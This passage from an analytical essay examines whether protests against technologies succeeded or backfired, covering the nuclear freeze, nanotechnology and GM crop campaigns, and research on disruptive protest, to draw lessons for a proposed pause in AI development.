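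A response can also satisfy the public without solving the problem. Meyer's example is the 1963 treaty that ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere after an international protest movement. The superpowers continued testing underground and carried out more tests than before. He still thinks the freeze mattered, arguing that the return of arms control gave Gorbachev room to make reforms that eventually ended the Cold War. Each step in that argument is open to dispute.

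### Harrison's estimates

Charlie Harrison, who studied protests against several technologies for a summer research project on existential risk, roughly estimated that the protests raised the probability of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points and the probability of the later treaties by 5 to 15 points. A 30-point effect on Reagan would mean that in 30 of every 100 imagined reruns of the 1980s, he would have changed course only with the protests.

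If the protests could affect the treaties only by changing Reagan's course, dividing the midpoints of the two ranges, 10 by 30, suggests that his shift raised the chance of a treaty by about 33 points. If the protests also worked through Gorbachev, as Wittner believes, Reagan's shift mattered less than that. So even on an estimate fairly favorable to the movement, the treaties depended heavily on other causes.

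Harrison's numbers rest on very little evidence. He spent two to four hours on each case, said that he might have missed important factors, and disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. His evidence on the freeze is much the same as Wittner's: the petitions and referendums, the House resolution, Reagan's new language and his remark to the secretary of state. None of it shows what Reagan would have done without a movement, which is what Harrison was estimating. He also described the shift as a move towards a "nuclear freeze", although Reagan never accepted one.

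Harrison at first defined his measure as if the event were certain once protests had taken place. A reader pointed out that this exaggerated the protests' influence, because something can happen and still have been unlikely. Harrison then changed the definition to the difference between the event's probability with protests and its probability without them.

He wanted to answer the claim that societies never turn down a powerful technology, and every case in which he credits protesters with influence ended in some restraint. That is a reasonable way to show that restraint is possible. But averaging his estimates would not show how often protests against a technology succeed, because the campaigns that achieved no restraint are missing.

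### Counting the same movement twice

Current arguments cite the freeze as both a success and a failure. An opinion piece in the Daily Hampshire Gazette, published in the part of Massachusetts where the first referendums took place, says the movement "succeeded" because it offered a simple, verifiable solution. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* concedes that the freeze never became national policy but still treats it as a success to learn from. An essay for the Foreign Policy Association argues that Reagan weakened the movement by embracing disarmament, and that people then stopped focusing on the freeze itself. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, revives the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

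Scholars also disagree. Maar lists Meyer, Cortright and Wittner among those who consider the movement effective, and J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson among those who do not. In his paper, Maar concludes that the campaign "did not fail" but fell victim to its own successes, while according to Cortright, he writes in his 2022 book that it "lost in 1984". The two statements are compatible, because a campaign can lose an election and a Senate vote and still change what a president says. Classifying movements only as wins or losses would miss such mixed results.

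Whether the freeze movement failed depends partly on what it demanded. Forsberg asked for a halt, and the superpowers eventually made reductions, which in one respect went further than a halt. But the United States was still putting new Trident missiles on its submarines in the 1990s, which her proposal would have forbidden. Wittner's statement that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s therefore goes too far. The coalition also included arms-control experts who wanted talks to resume and pacifists who wanted abolition, so the same treaties satisfied some members and disappointed others. Meyer (2012), in *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?*, says the outcome was both less and more than most activists had thought possible, and leaves readers to decide whether to call it a victory.

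The verdict depends just as much on when the movement is judged. At the end of 1984 it would have failed almost any test, but by 1992 it would have passed a generous one. By Gamson's two measures, the movement arguably won acceptance, but it won new advantages only if the later treaties count.

One disputed case can considerably change the success rate in a small sample. In a hypothetical list of ten campaigns against dangerous technologies, three clearly won, five clearly lost and two are as disputed as the freeze. The success rate is 30% if both disputed cases count as losses and 50% if both count as wins. A strategist should report the range, because either figure alone would conceal a historical judgment about the disputed cases.

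The greater danger is judging campaigns by different tests. Admirers of the freeze credit it with any change in the right direction over the next decade, while a forgotten campaign counts as a failure if it did not win its demand. If change in the right direction within ten years is enough for the freeze, it has to be enough for every campaign on the list, including those that had no visible part in the change. Otherwise the scoring reintroduces survivorship bias, even when the strategist has included the failures.

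The same facts also support different lessons depending on whether the freeze is judged a success or a failure. If it succeeded, its simple demand and its alliance with churches look like reasons for that success. If it failed, the same simplicity looks like the weakness that let Congress pass an empty version and let Reagan adopt the movement's language.

### What a pause in AI development shares with the freeze

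A proposed pause in AI development has the nuclear freeze's main advantage, a demand that anyone can understand. Both proposals would stop a race without dismantling what already exists. Both can be made mutual, which answers the objection that one side would be disarming alone. Opponents of the freeze still argued that it would lock in a Soviet lead.

The political openings look similar too. Meyer's condition, that experts take a dispute to the public, holds for AI at least in part. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a critical essay from August 2026, reports that thousands of AI company employees had signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have already proposed a bill against building more AI computing power in the United States. The freeze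 campaign's experience in Congress is a reason to check what such a bill still does after amendments, and what its supporters vote for in the following weeks.

A government could absorb the demand in much the same way. It might open safety talks with China or limit the release of the most dangerous models, and many worried voters would reasonably feel that somebody was dealing with the problem. Those steps could be valuable, but companies could keep training more powerful systems.

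The differences between the nuclear freeze and an AI pause mostly make a pause harder to win. Two governments owned the weapons Forsberg wanted to freeze, and stopping would have saved them money. Private companies build the leading AI systems, and a pause would cost their investors a great deal. Satellites could count missile silos, and seismographs could detect most underground tests. Inspectors have no comparably simple way to tell from outside what a data centre is computing. Adults in 1982 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, whereas the worst outcomes AI campaigners warn about have not happened.

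The freeze movement also had time to wait. Its defenders mostly point to events between seven and twelve years after Forsberg published her proposal. The delay was dangerous, but no nuclear war happened in the meantime, and governments could still dismantle the missiles they had built while ignoring her. An AI campaign that started in 2026 and repeated the freeze's record would see a first treaty in about 2033 and a second in about 2037. If its own warnings about the speed of AI are right, companies would have built the systems it wanted to prevent long before then. Copies of a trained model are also much harder to find and destroy than missiles.

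## Why did opposition to nanotechnology stall when opposition to GM crops did not?

The later campaigns against genetically modified (GM) crops and nanotechnology are closer to the case of AI than the nuclear freeze was, because they opposed commercial technologies. Some activists worked on both, and in each case they argued that companies were selling products whose risks nobody had properly studied. They won a de facto moratorium on new GM crops in Europe but changed much less in the United States. No government declared a moratorium on nanotechnology.

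Nanotechnology means making and using things smaller than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Some materials become stronger or more reactive at the nanometre scale, and by the early 2000s manufacturers were using them in sunscreens, coatings and computer chips.

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that escaped machines might keep copying themselves until they had consumed every living thing and turned the world into "grey goo". Nobody has built such a machine. But people used the word "nanotechnology" for both Drexler's machines and the particles in sunscreen, and the public debate often confused the two.

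### The ETC Group asks for a halt

The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation, campaigned on farming before it turned to nanotechnology. Under an earlier name, it had opposed crops engineered to produce infertile seeds, calling the method "Terminator technology". In 1999 the seed company Monsanto promised not to sell such seeds, and in 2000 the members of the UN biodiversity convention recommended against field tests for the time being. So with very few staff and a frightening name for the technology, the group had recently won something close to a moratorium.

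In the summer of 2002, ETC Group called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, because research suggested that the particles could enter living cells and build up in animals' organs. Its report *The Big Down* (2003) also demanded a stop to all research on molecular manufacturing of the kind Drexler had described. A New York Times article carried by the Taipei Times (2003) compared the group's reports to Microsoft's software, because each new one kept the old material and added more.

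ETC Group's director, Pat Mooney, told Semiconductor Digest (2003) that his highest priority was an international convention for evaluating new technologies, rather than either moratorium. In April, the group's *Size Matters!* (2003) made the narrower case that regulators did not test nano-sized versions of substances they had already approved, although people were rubbing them on their children as sunscreen. Two recent studies had also found that carbon nanotubes could damage the lungs of mice.

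Mike Roco, who ran the US government's nanotechnology programme, said that 90% of *The Big Down* was real material but that its conclusions did not follow. The law professor Glenn Reynolds compared a ban on molecular manufacturing to a ban on faster-than-light travel. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology shared some of the group's worries but, according to Nanotechnology Now, thought a global shutdown would drive research underground.

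Mooney also had trouble explaining why anyone should delay a technology he admired. He called nanotechnology's potential usefulness "phenomenal", according to the Foresight Institute, and Reason's *The Smaller the Better* mocked him for wanting to delay technologies he thought could end hunger and disease.

The campaign against nanotechnology had plenty of publicity. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of murderous nanomachines, came out in late 2002. A few months later newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about the technology, and ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* describes "grey goo" headlines on front pages around the world. But few large organisations took up the demand for a halt. Jaspers (2012) points out in *Not Another GMO* that environmental and consumer groups were busy with GM crops and a new European chemicals law, and had little spare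 money or staff. Friends of the Earth did call for a moratorium in 2008, but only on nanomaterials in food.

### Drexler loses the argument in Washington

Drexler never wanted a moratorium. He and his colleagues had founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for molecular machines, which they expected to bring enormous benefits if developed carefully. They relied on insider tactics such as conferences, technical guidelines and briefings for officials. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought their fears to a much larger audience with a *Wired* article warning that self-replicating machines could endanger humanity. According to a briefing for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, many experts dismissed the article as science fiction, though it had energised the debate.

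The American government had just begun to spend heavily on nanotechnology, and in 2003 Congress authorised nearly $3.7 billion over four years. An early version of the bill would also have ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. According to The New Atlantis, this was replaced late in the process with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into structures. Chemists had already achieved that, so the study could no longer settle whether Drexler was right. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, told a reporter that the Alliance had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. Officials considered Drexler's ideas "too far out" even for a feasibility study, according to Foresight Institute's *Let the Nanotech Wars Begin*.

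*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) is an exchange between Drexler and the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, published that December. Smalley argued that no machine could control every atom in a chemical reaction, because its fingers would themselves be made of atoms, and so would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his design needed no such fingers, and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and can make only a limited range of materials. He ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

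The New Atlantis thought that Drexler and Smalley had talked past each other, and that politicians had voted for the funding largely because of Drexler's vision. One congressman spoke of moving into "an age of self-replication". But once the funding arrived, the chemists and companies receiving it had good reason to avoid Drexler, who was associated with the end of the world. Muehlhauser (2017), a study of how new fields grow, lists molecular nanotechnology under "failure modes", next to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later.

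Drexler's opponents may have been right about the chemistry, but Congress had dropped the study that might have tested his claims. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible. In 2004 Drexler argued that factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, and said he regretted using the phrase "grey goo".

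### Disrupted debates and bombs

The French government organised public debates on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010. Protesters in Grenoble, a centre of nanotechnology research, prevented the meeting there, and the organisers cancelled other meetings. Some protesters called nanotechnology "totalitarian", and a local group argued that anyone who took part in the debates was accepting decisions the government had already made.

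In Mexico in 2011, a small extremist group sent bombs to scientists, and one bomb injured two academics. Two scholars writing in The Conversation, one of whom had worked on nanotechnology safety for the US government, mention such attacks as a disturbing part of the technology's early years. No government restricted nanotechnology because of the attacks.

### What governments did instead

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the risks of nanotechnology. They reported in July 2004 that they had found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They took nanoparticles much more seriously, because at least some were probably more toxic, gram for gram, than larger particles of the same chemical, and carbon nanotubes might act like asbestos.

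The academies recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous, and that nobody release free nanoparticles into the environment, for instance to clean polluted groundwater, until scientists knew more. They also wanted a research centre with £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years. Ministers accepted much of the report but declined to set up the centre. Five years later, Responsible Nano Forum's *5 years on* collected 28 assessments of the report's legacy under a title that included the question of whether it had been "a beacon or just a landmark".

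The European Union increased its nanotechnology funding from about €45 million a year around 2000 to a planned €3.5 billion for 2007 to 2013. Between 2001 and 2012 it spent almost €19 million on ethical, legal and social questions, well under 1% of its nanotechnology budget. Some of that money paid for public dialogues and for training that helped campaign groups understand the science. Officials published a voluntary code of conduct for researchers, and governments in Germany, Austria and Switzerland mostly relied on cooperation and self-regulation, according to Kurath (2014).

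Binding rules came later and covered less than campaigners wanted. In 2009 the EU required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials in their products. Germany worried that shoppers would read the label as a warning. Jaspers repeats a rumour that the industry accepted labelling to avoid stricter checks before sale. France made companies report the nanomaterials they produced or imported. French legislators had promised this register in August 2009, before the public debates began, so the disruption of those debates can't have been the reason for it. Green members of the European Parliament tried and failed to have all nanomaterials treated as very dangerous chemicals.

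Whether the opposition failed depends on the demand. The ETC Group got neither of the moratoriums it wanted, nor its international convention. Drexler did not get the study he wanted, or much influence over the research his book had helped to inspire. But people worried about nanoparticles got safety research, labels and official recognition that the risk was real. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) claimed that the government had expected the academies to declare nanotechnology safe, and that their report had vindicated its critics.

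The ETC Group's experience with nanoparticles roughly fits what Gamson called pre-emption, in which a group makes gains without being accepted. The group probably deserves only part of the credit, though, because the German parliament's technology office and the insurer Swiss Re raised similar concerns in 2003 and 2004. Officials also had a strong motive to avoid another fight like the one over GM crops, so some of the precautions on nanotechnology may be an effect of the earlier movement.

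It is hard to tell from outside whether a movement has been absorbed or has partly succeeded. Officials answered the demand for a halt with research and dialogue, and production continued. In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide as a food additive, partly because it contains nanoparticles that might damage DNA. A strategist who judged the campaigns in 2010 would have missed this, but the ban came twenty years after the ETC Group's first call for a halt, so it is unclear how much credit the campaigns deserve.

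### GM crops in Europe and the United States

GM crops contain genes that scientists have added, often to help a plant survive weedkiller or resist insects. Charlie Harrison, who made the rough estimates for the nuclear freeze, spent far longer on GM crops. His 2023 report drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. He chose this case because powerful companies expected to make a lot of money from GM crops and no disaster had shown that the crops were dangerous.

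Most Europeans had hardly heard of GM food in the mid-1980s. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people who ate infected beef. GM soya arrived from the United States that year, and the next February scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Newspaper coverage of GM food grew and became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

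Starting in 1997, several governments banned GM crops that the EU had approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and most of its large competitors followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments announced they would block new approvals, and together they had enough votes to do it. The EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004. By 2018 European farmers were planting roughly 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

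The movement against GM crops did not need huge crowds. Harrison found no protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Some activists destroyed field trials, partly to make them more expensive. The number of trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, and Harrison thinks the destruction contributed. But companies also had less reason to test crops that supermarkets wouldn't stock and governments wouldn't approve.

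Seifert (2022), in *Bio-Luddism in France, Germany, and Spain*, compares three countries where activists destroyed GM crops and finds that the political effects varied with national circumstances. France and Germany eventually banned the only GM maize that farmers could grow, while Spain became its main European producer. Someone who looked only at France could easily conclude that destroying crops works.

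Campaigners may not have started the public's turn against GM food. For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed scientists, regulators and campaigners involved in the British dispute. Some of the scientists blamed campaign groups for spreading lies, but Kearnes and colleagues concluded that the national groups had mostly followed public unease. Greenpeace protested against a shipment of Monsanto's soya in 1996 and then didn't know what to do next, and Friends of the Earth took up the issue only in 1998. The account may favour the campaigners, because the interviews took place years later and some of the researchers had been involved in the dispute. But the dates don't depend on memory, and they suggest that two of the most famous groups joined late.

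American campaigners used many of the same arguments against the same crops and companies. They won a few victories. Monsanto gave up its GM potato in 2001 after large buyers, including McDonald's, turned against it, and shelved its GM wheat in 2004 when farmers feared losing customers in Japan and Europe. But by 1999 American farmers were planting about half their soya fields with GM seed. Polls found that around nine in ten Americans wanted labels on GM food, but Congress did not require them until 2016.

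### Testing the explanations

Writers usually attribute the European victory over GM crops to conditions that helped campaigners there. Comparing that campaign with the failed ones against GM crops in America and against nanotechnology can show whether the failed campaigns lacked those conditions.

| | GM crops in Europe | GM crops in the United States | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food scare | Mad cow disease, 1996 | None comparable | Europeans still remembered mad cow disease |
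| Retailers | Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients | Most kept them | Few came under pressure |
| Farmers | Many opposed or indifferent | Quick to adopt | Not much involved |
| Products | Food that shoppers could not avoid | Mostly animal feed, oil and syrup | Ingredients that few people knew about |
| Preparation | Little | Regulators had approved crops before most people noticed | Safety research and public dialogue |
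| Result | De facto moratorium | Widespread planting | Research, labels and no moratorium |

The food scare probably mattered, since British ministers had spent years assuring people that beef was safe. It can't be the whole explanation, because opposition to GM food was much higher in Greece, which had yet to find an infected cow, than in Britain, where the disease was concentrated. Nanotechnology also had a scare. In 2006 around a hundred Germans reported breathing problems after using a household spray called Magic Nano, and the ETC Group repeated its call for a moratorium. Investigators found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, but that doesn't stop it from being a "trigger event", Harrison's term for a shocking incident that suddenly draws attention to an issue. Harrison counts Dolly the sheep as one, though she had nothing to do with GM soya. Leaving Magic Nano off a list of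 trigger events makes them look more reliable than they are.

The evidence on retailers fits the two outcomes better. Supermarkets could replace GM ingredients fairly cheaply, and once one chain had done so, its rivals had a reason to follow. Jaspers reports that when a senior EU official asked shops to explain nanotechnology to their customers, they were sceptical but not under pressure to remove anything. In the American potato and wheat cases, too, Monsanto retreated when its buyers did. This doesn't show that retailers acted independently of public opinion, since European supermarkets were responding to shoppers who were already hostile.

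Farmers' interests help explain why opposition to GM crops achieved more in Europe than in the United States. American soya and maize growers made money from GM seed, so they had reason to defend it. Few European farmers had planted any, so they lost almost nothing under a moratorium. Farmers' interests don't explain why the campaign against nanotechnology stalled, since farmers had little stake in nanotechnology products such as sunscreen.

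At first, shoppers could not tell which foods contained GM ingredients, because American exporters mixed GM and ordinary soya and European manufacturers had trouble avoiding the mixture. Being denied a choice about what they ate seems to have angered people more than the sight of any product. Nanomaterials were just as hard to spot, but fewer people knew to look for them. In the academies' 2004 survey, only 29% of Britons had heard of nanotechnology, and most of those who could define it expected it to improve life. *Better safe than sorry*, a review of research on the United States, Britain and Germany, found that consumers were still poorly informed about nanotechnology and its uses in products.

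Jaspers puts more weight on preparation. He compares the technologies on scientific uncertainty, ethical objections, the balance of risks and benefits, and the kind of companies involved. Nanotechnology looked at least as easy to attack as GM crops, so he concludes that the technology itself does not explain why opposition stalled. The EU had much more of its own money at stake in nanotechnology, and its officials had learned from the GM dispute. They offered research and new rules before governments and campaign groups could take fixed positions. Companies also prepared. Corporate Watch's *How Many Anti-Nano Angels Can Dance on the Head of a Pin?* reports that a public relations firm that had promoted GM crops invited about 30 companies to discuss a nanotechnology lobby.

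This may have helped, but most of the dialogue programmes started after 2004, when the public was already calm because hardly anyone had heard of the subject. France, which held a series of national debates, also had the worst disruption. Jaspers calls his study exploratory and admits that learning is hard to prove. The safest reading is that preparation removed some possible causes of a public fight, but it is unclear whether a fight would have happened without it.

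Approval rules also differed in a way that fits all three outcomes. In Europe a GM crop needed official approval before anyone could grow or sell it, and a minority of governments could withhold that approval. Opponents only had to prevent a change, an advantage that Baumgartner's team found among defenders of existing policy. In the United States the responsible agencies favoured the crops, and no group of states could block a federal decision. Most nanomaterials needed no new approval, so opponents had to persuade governments to write new rules for products already on sale.

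Studying Europe's victory alone would not show which of these conditions mattered, because nearly all of them were present there. The same arguments, companies and crops were not enough to produce a moratorium in the United States, and European caution and experienced campaigners were not enough to produce one on nanotechnology. Three cases are enough to rule out simple explanations, but too few to measure how much each remaining condition mattered. One moratorium in three campaigns is also not a base rate, because the campaigns are not a sample from a complete list of disputed technologies.

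### Harrison's conclusions for an AI pause

Harrison wanted to know whether protests could bring about a US-led pause in AI development within about five years. He was fairly confident of his history of GM crops but less confident of its lessons for AI, which he had spent about ten more hours on. He concluded that protests could increase concern about AI, but that a pause would be hard to achieve soon because no party in power supported one. By contrast, Green parties were in several European governments in the late 1990s. Some American politicians have since proposed restrictions on AI, including the bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, but they do not control Congress.

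Several of his reasons for optimism look weaker beside the two stalled campaigns. He noted that over half of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, but a larger majority wanted GM labels for years without getting them. He also noted that small AI protests had attracted a lot of press coverage. The ETC Group also got a lot of coverage, but most Britons still could not say what nanotechnology was. Finally, he argued that biotechnology companies had probably lobbied harder than AI companies were doing in 2023. That comparison was fair when he made it, and he put OpenAI's value at around $30 billion. Investors now value OpenAI at many times that, and AI companies spend far more on lobbying than they did then.

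Harrison doubted that corporate campaigns could stop AI development as they had helped to stop GM food. He thought AI companies were willing to lose money for years, and that people used AI in too many ways for an effective boycott. But he thought public pressure could change particular practices, and cited Google, which let a military contract lapse in 2018 after thousands of employees objected.

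He thought the public would lose little from a pause, because people could keep the AI systems they already used. The European moratorium supports him, since it stopped new approvals without automatically cancelling old ones. But European shoppers gained almost nothing from GM soya, whereas many people find AI useful and expect the next version to be better. In that respect, AI users are more like the American farmers who had already bought the seed.

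He advised protesters to talk less about probabilities of extinction and more about injustice, such as a few executives taking risks on everyone else's behalf. He suggested allying with artists whose work companies had used to train AI. He opposed sabotage, which he thought would drive away supporters and provoke a crackdown, but was open to disrupting prominent AI events. Most of this advice draws on the European campaign and on general research on protest. American GM campaigners also had an injustice to point to and a company to blame, so neither can be enough without the other conditions.

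A reader objected that Europe's restrictions had been a mistake, because scientists broadly agree that approved GM foods are safe. Harrison accepted this but argued that concerns about AI were more credible. A campaign can win even when it is wrong about the danger, so its victory is not evidence that its warnings were sound.

Harrison also thought that Europe's divided system had helped campaigners, because stricter countries could hold back the rest. He doubted that American states could do the same for AI, since a company facing strict rules in California could move to Texas. European campaigners also benefited because GM crops needed government approval, whereas a company generally doesn't need permission to train a larger AI model, so officials have no approval to withhold. If governments required a licence for the largest training runs, opponents would be closer to the position of the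 five governments in 1999. That requirement would take a new law, and neither the American GM campaigners nor the ETC Group had the votes to pass one.

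## When does a campaign make things worse for its own cause?

The ETC Group's campaign stalled and never won the moratorium it demanded, but nanotechnology regulation would probably have been no stronger without the campaign. Other campaigns damage their own cause, but strategists who study only successful ones never come across them.

It takes more evidence to call a campaign counterproductive than to call it stalled. Knowing what a campaign demanded and what happened next is enough to tell whether it stalled, but calling it counterproductive also requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Support may fall after a protest because of an election or a recession. The verdict also depends on whose reaction is measured. The review *When Are Social Protests Effective?* (2023) advises researchers to specify the type of action, the audience and the outcome. A roadblock could turn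 drivers against a group in the same week that it persuades a minister to meet the group's politer allies.

The lawsuits against American gun makers are one of the clearer cases of a campaign hurting its own cause, because Congress passed the 2005 immunity law to stop such suits. But the size of the harm depends on how many later suits would have succeeded, and judges had already thrown out most of the early ones.

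Campaigns can harm their causes in at least four ways. They can lose public support, provoke their opponents into organising, win a reform that reduces the pressure for further change, or draw money and competitors into the activity they oppose.

### Losing the public

Disruptive protests seem to have lost animal advocates some goodwill. Faunalytics, a group that does research for animal advocates, reports in *Tactics In Practice* that nearly half of the people who remembered seeing a disruptive protest had felt angry with the activists and were less likely to do anything for animals. No other form of advocacy had such a large backfire effect. Faunalytics also estimated that disruptive protest had led 4% of Americans to cut down on animal products, compared with 10% for other protest.

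People are poor judges of why they changed their diet, though, and those who got angry may have already disliked animal activists. Protesters may also have had a different audience in mind. The cage-free campaigns used protests to worry companies, and they did not need shoppers to approve of the protests.

Experiments avoid the problem of prior dislike by randomly assigning people to read about different protests. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six for *The activist's dilemma* and registered their plans for three in advance. The six had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology blog. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six experiments, people gave less support to movements that used more extreme actions,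 and in five they also gave less support to the cause.

Participants saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less connected to the activists and identified with them less. Feinberg and colleagues call this a dilemma because the same actions can also draw attention to a cause and pressure institutions.

Özden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that everyone in an experiment sees the protest, whereas in real life extreme actions reach far more people than moderate ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a march reaches 1,000 people and wins over 20 of them, while a roadblock reaches 100,000 and wins over 500. The roadblock persuades a smaller share of viewers but more people in total. But if it puts off 500 people instead, its greater reach makes the harm worse. So Özden's objection holds only if extreme protest leaves viewers more sympathetic than no protest would. Comparing extreme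 protests with moderate ones can't show whether it does.

Extreme protest may also help groups that take no part in it. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one invented group, then all read the same description of a second invented group, which was moderate. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

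| Support for | If the first group was peaceful | If the first group was radical | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first group (animal rights) | 3.94 | 2.99 | about −0.49 |
| The moderate group (animal rights) | 5.01 | 5.25 | about +0.14 |
| The moderate group (climate) | 69.3 | 73.2 | about +0.14 |

The two experiments used different scales, so their results can be compared only in the last column. A gain of 0.14 standard deviations is small. It would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost more than three times as much support as the moderate group gained.

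Only the radical group's tactics had this effect. Demanding an end to fossil fuels within a year, instead of over 15 years, made no significant difference to support for the moderate climate group. AI campaigners sometimes hope that demanding a total ban will make reporting rules look reasonable, but these experiments give that hope little support.

In the later experiments, reading about radical tactics did not reduce people's willingness to eat less meat or support climate policy. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that extreme protest hurts the cause itself. Participants in the later experiments had also read about a moderate group, which may have reassured them.

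Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour a positive result, because people who read about two groups within minutes of each other can easily see the contrast. In real politics, opponents can insist that the two groups are one, and the moderates might then lose support.

### The law-and-order vote

In 1964 Barry Goldwater promised voters "law and order" and lost the presidential election by a landslide. Richard Nixon made a similar promise in 1968 and won. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) examined whether Black-led protests helped cause the change. He compared counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before an election with similar counties farther away. In a county that was 90% white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while nearby violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

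Protests don't happen at random, so Wasow also used rainfall to estimate their effect on voting. In April 1968, 137 violent protests followed the murder of Martin Luther King. Rain tends to keep people indoors, but a wet week in April has no obvious effect of its own on how people vote in November. Comparing wetter and drier counties that were at least 90% white, he estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rain just before the murder, or later in the month when few protests took place, had no significant relationship with the vote.

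He then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violence, using a smaller effect of about two points. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, won about 75% of the simulations. He assumed that every vote Humphrey lost because of the violence went to Nixon.

The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns against applying this result to the present, because racial tension then was close to its peak for the century and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. Wasow also cites studies that point the other way. Enos and two colleagues found that rioting in Los Angeles made voters more liberal on some education measures. Other researchers found that unrest led to higher welfare spending under certain conditions and made white leaders more willing to support affirmative action.

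Whether the violence was counterproductive also depends on which outcome you look at. If the movement needed a Democratic president, the violence probably hurt it. But a week after King's murder, Congress passed a civil rights act that outlawed discrimination in housing. The same law included an anti-riot provision that conservatives had added.

### How often does protest backfire?

*Social Change and Protests* (Apollo Surveys, 2023) surveyed 120 academics who study movements and related subjects. They rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success. However, while 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues with high awareness and support, such as climate change, only 30% thought so for issues that people know about but mostly don't support, such as opposition to vaccines. One respondent warned that raising awareness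 can also help opponents mobilise.

These are scholars' opinions, and they may reflect the same bias because scholars have mostly studied movements that managed to mobilise. Still, the difference between 69% and 30% is large enough to matter for AI campaigners. In a British survey cited by Transformer, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. That puts AI regulation closer to climate policy than to opposition to vaccines, at least in Britain. A permanent ban on advanced AI may be less popular.

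Michael Dickens, in *Do Protests Work?* (2025), reviewed only natural experiments, in which something outside the protesters' control, usually rain, affects where protests take place. He found five, including Wasow's study of violent protest. He set aside a study of the Black Lives Matter protests because its method also detected "effects" of rain in most of the periods when he expected none, including one period a month before the protests began. The other three covered the conservative Tea Party, the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day in 1970.

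In those three studies, nonviolent protest increased votes or support for the protesters' side by about 1.6 points on average. To allow for unpublished studies, Dickens added three hypothetical studies that found no effect. The average fell to 0.8 points and was only just statistically significant. He was 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts. He also disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work.

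The evidence leans positive, but it comes from only three studies, which have their own survivorship problem. All three movements could already draw large crowds across the United States, so the studies measure what such a movement loses when it rains on its protests. They are a poor guide to small AI protests, whose main difficulty is persuading people to turn up.

Researchers who have looked for a backlash against climate protest have mostly not found one. Grist describes a Yale review of 50 recent studies which found that protests, even disruptive ones, tend to move news coverage and public opinion towards the climate cause. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) highlights a study in which protests turned unconcerned people into concerned ones and made no group less concerned. The fund gives money to climate protesters, so it has an interest in that finding.

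Social Change Lab also found no backlash when it polled the British public before and after disruptive climate protests. A reader of the group's report, *Protest movements*, objected that people may tell pollsters what they think the pollsters want to hear. The author replied that he had already treated the polling as his weakest evidence.

These results and the experiments by Feinberg and colleagues can both be right, because people can dislike protesters and still worry more about the climate after hearing about them. Most people also already supported action on climate change, and the academics thought disruption worked best for causes with that kind of support.

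### Reforms that take the pressure off

Officials sometimes make concessions to calm a movement down. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, which let the superpowers keep testing underground, may be an example. Governments did not sign a treaty against all tests until 1996.

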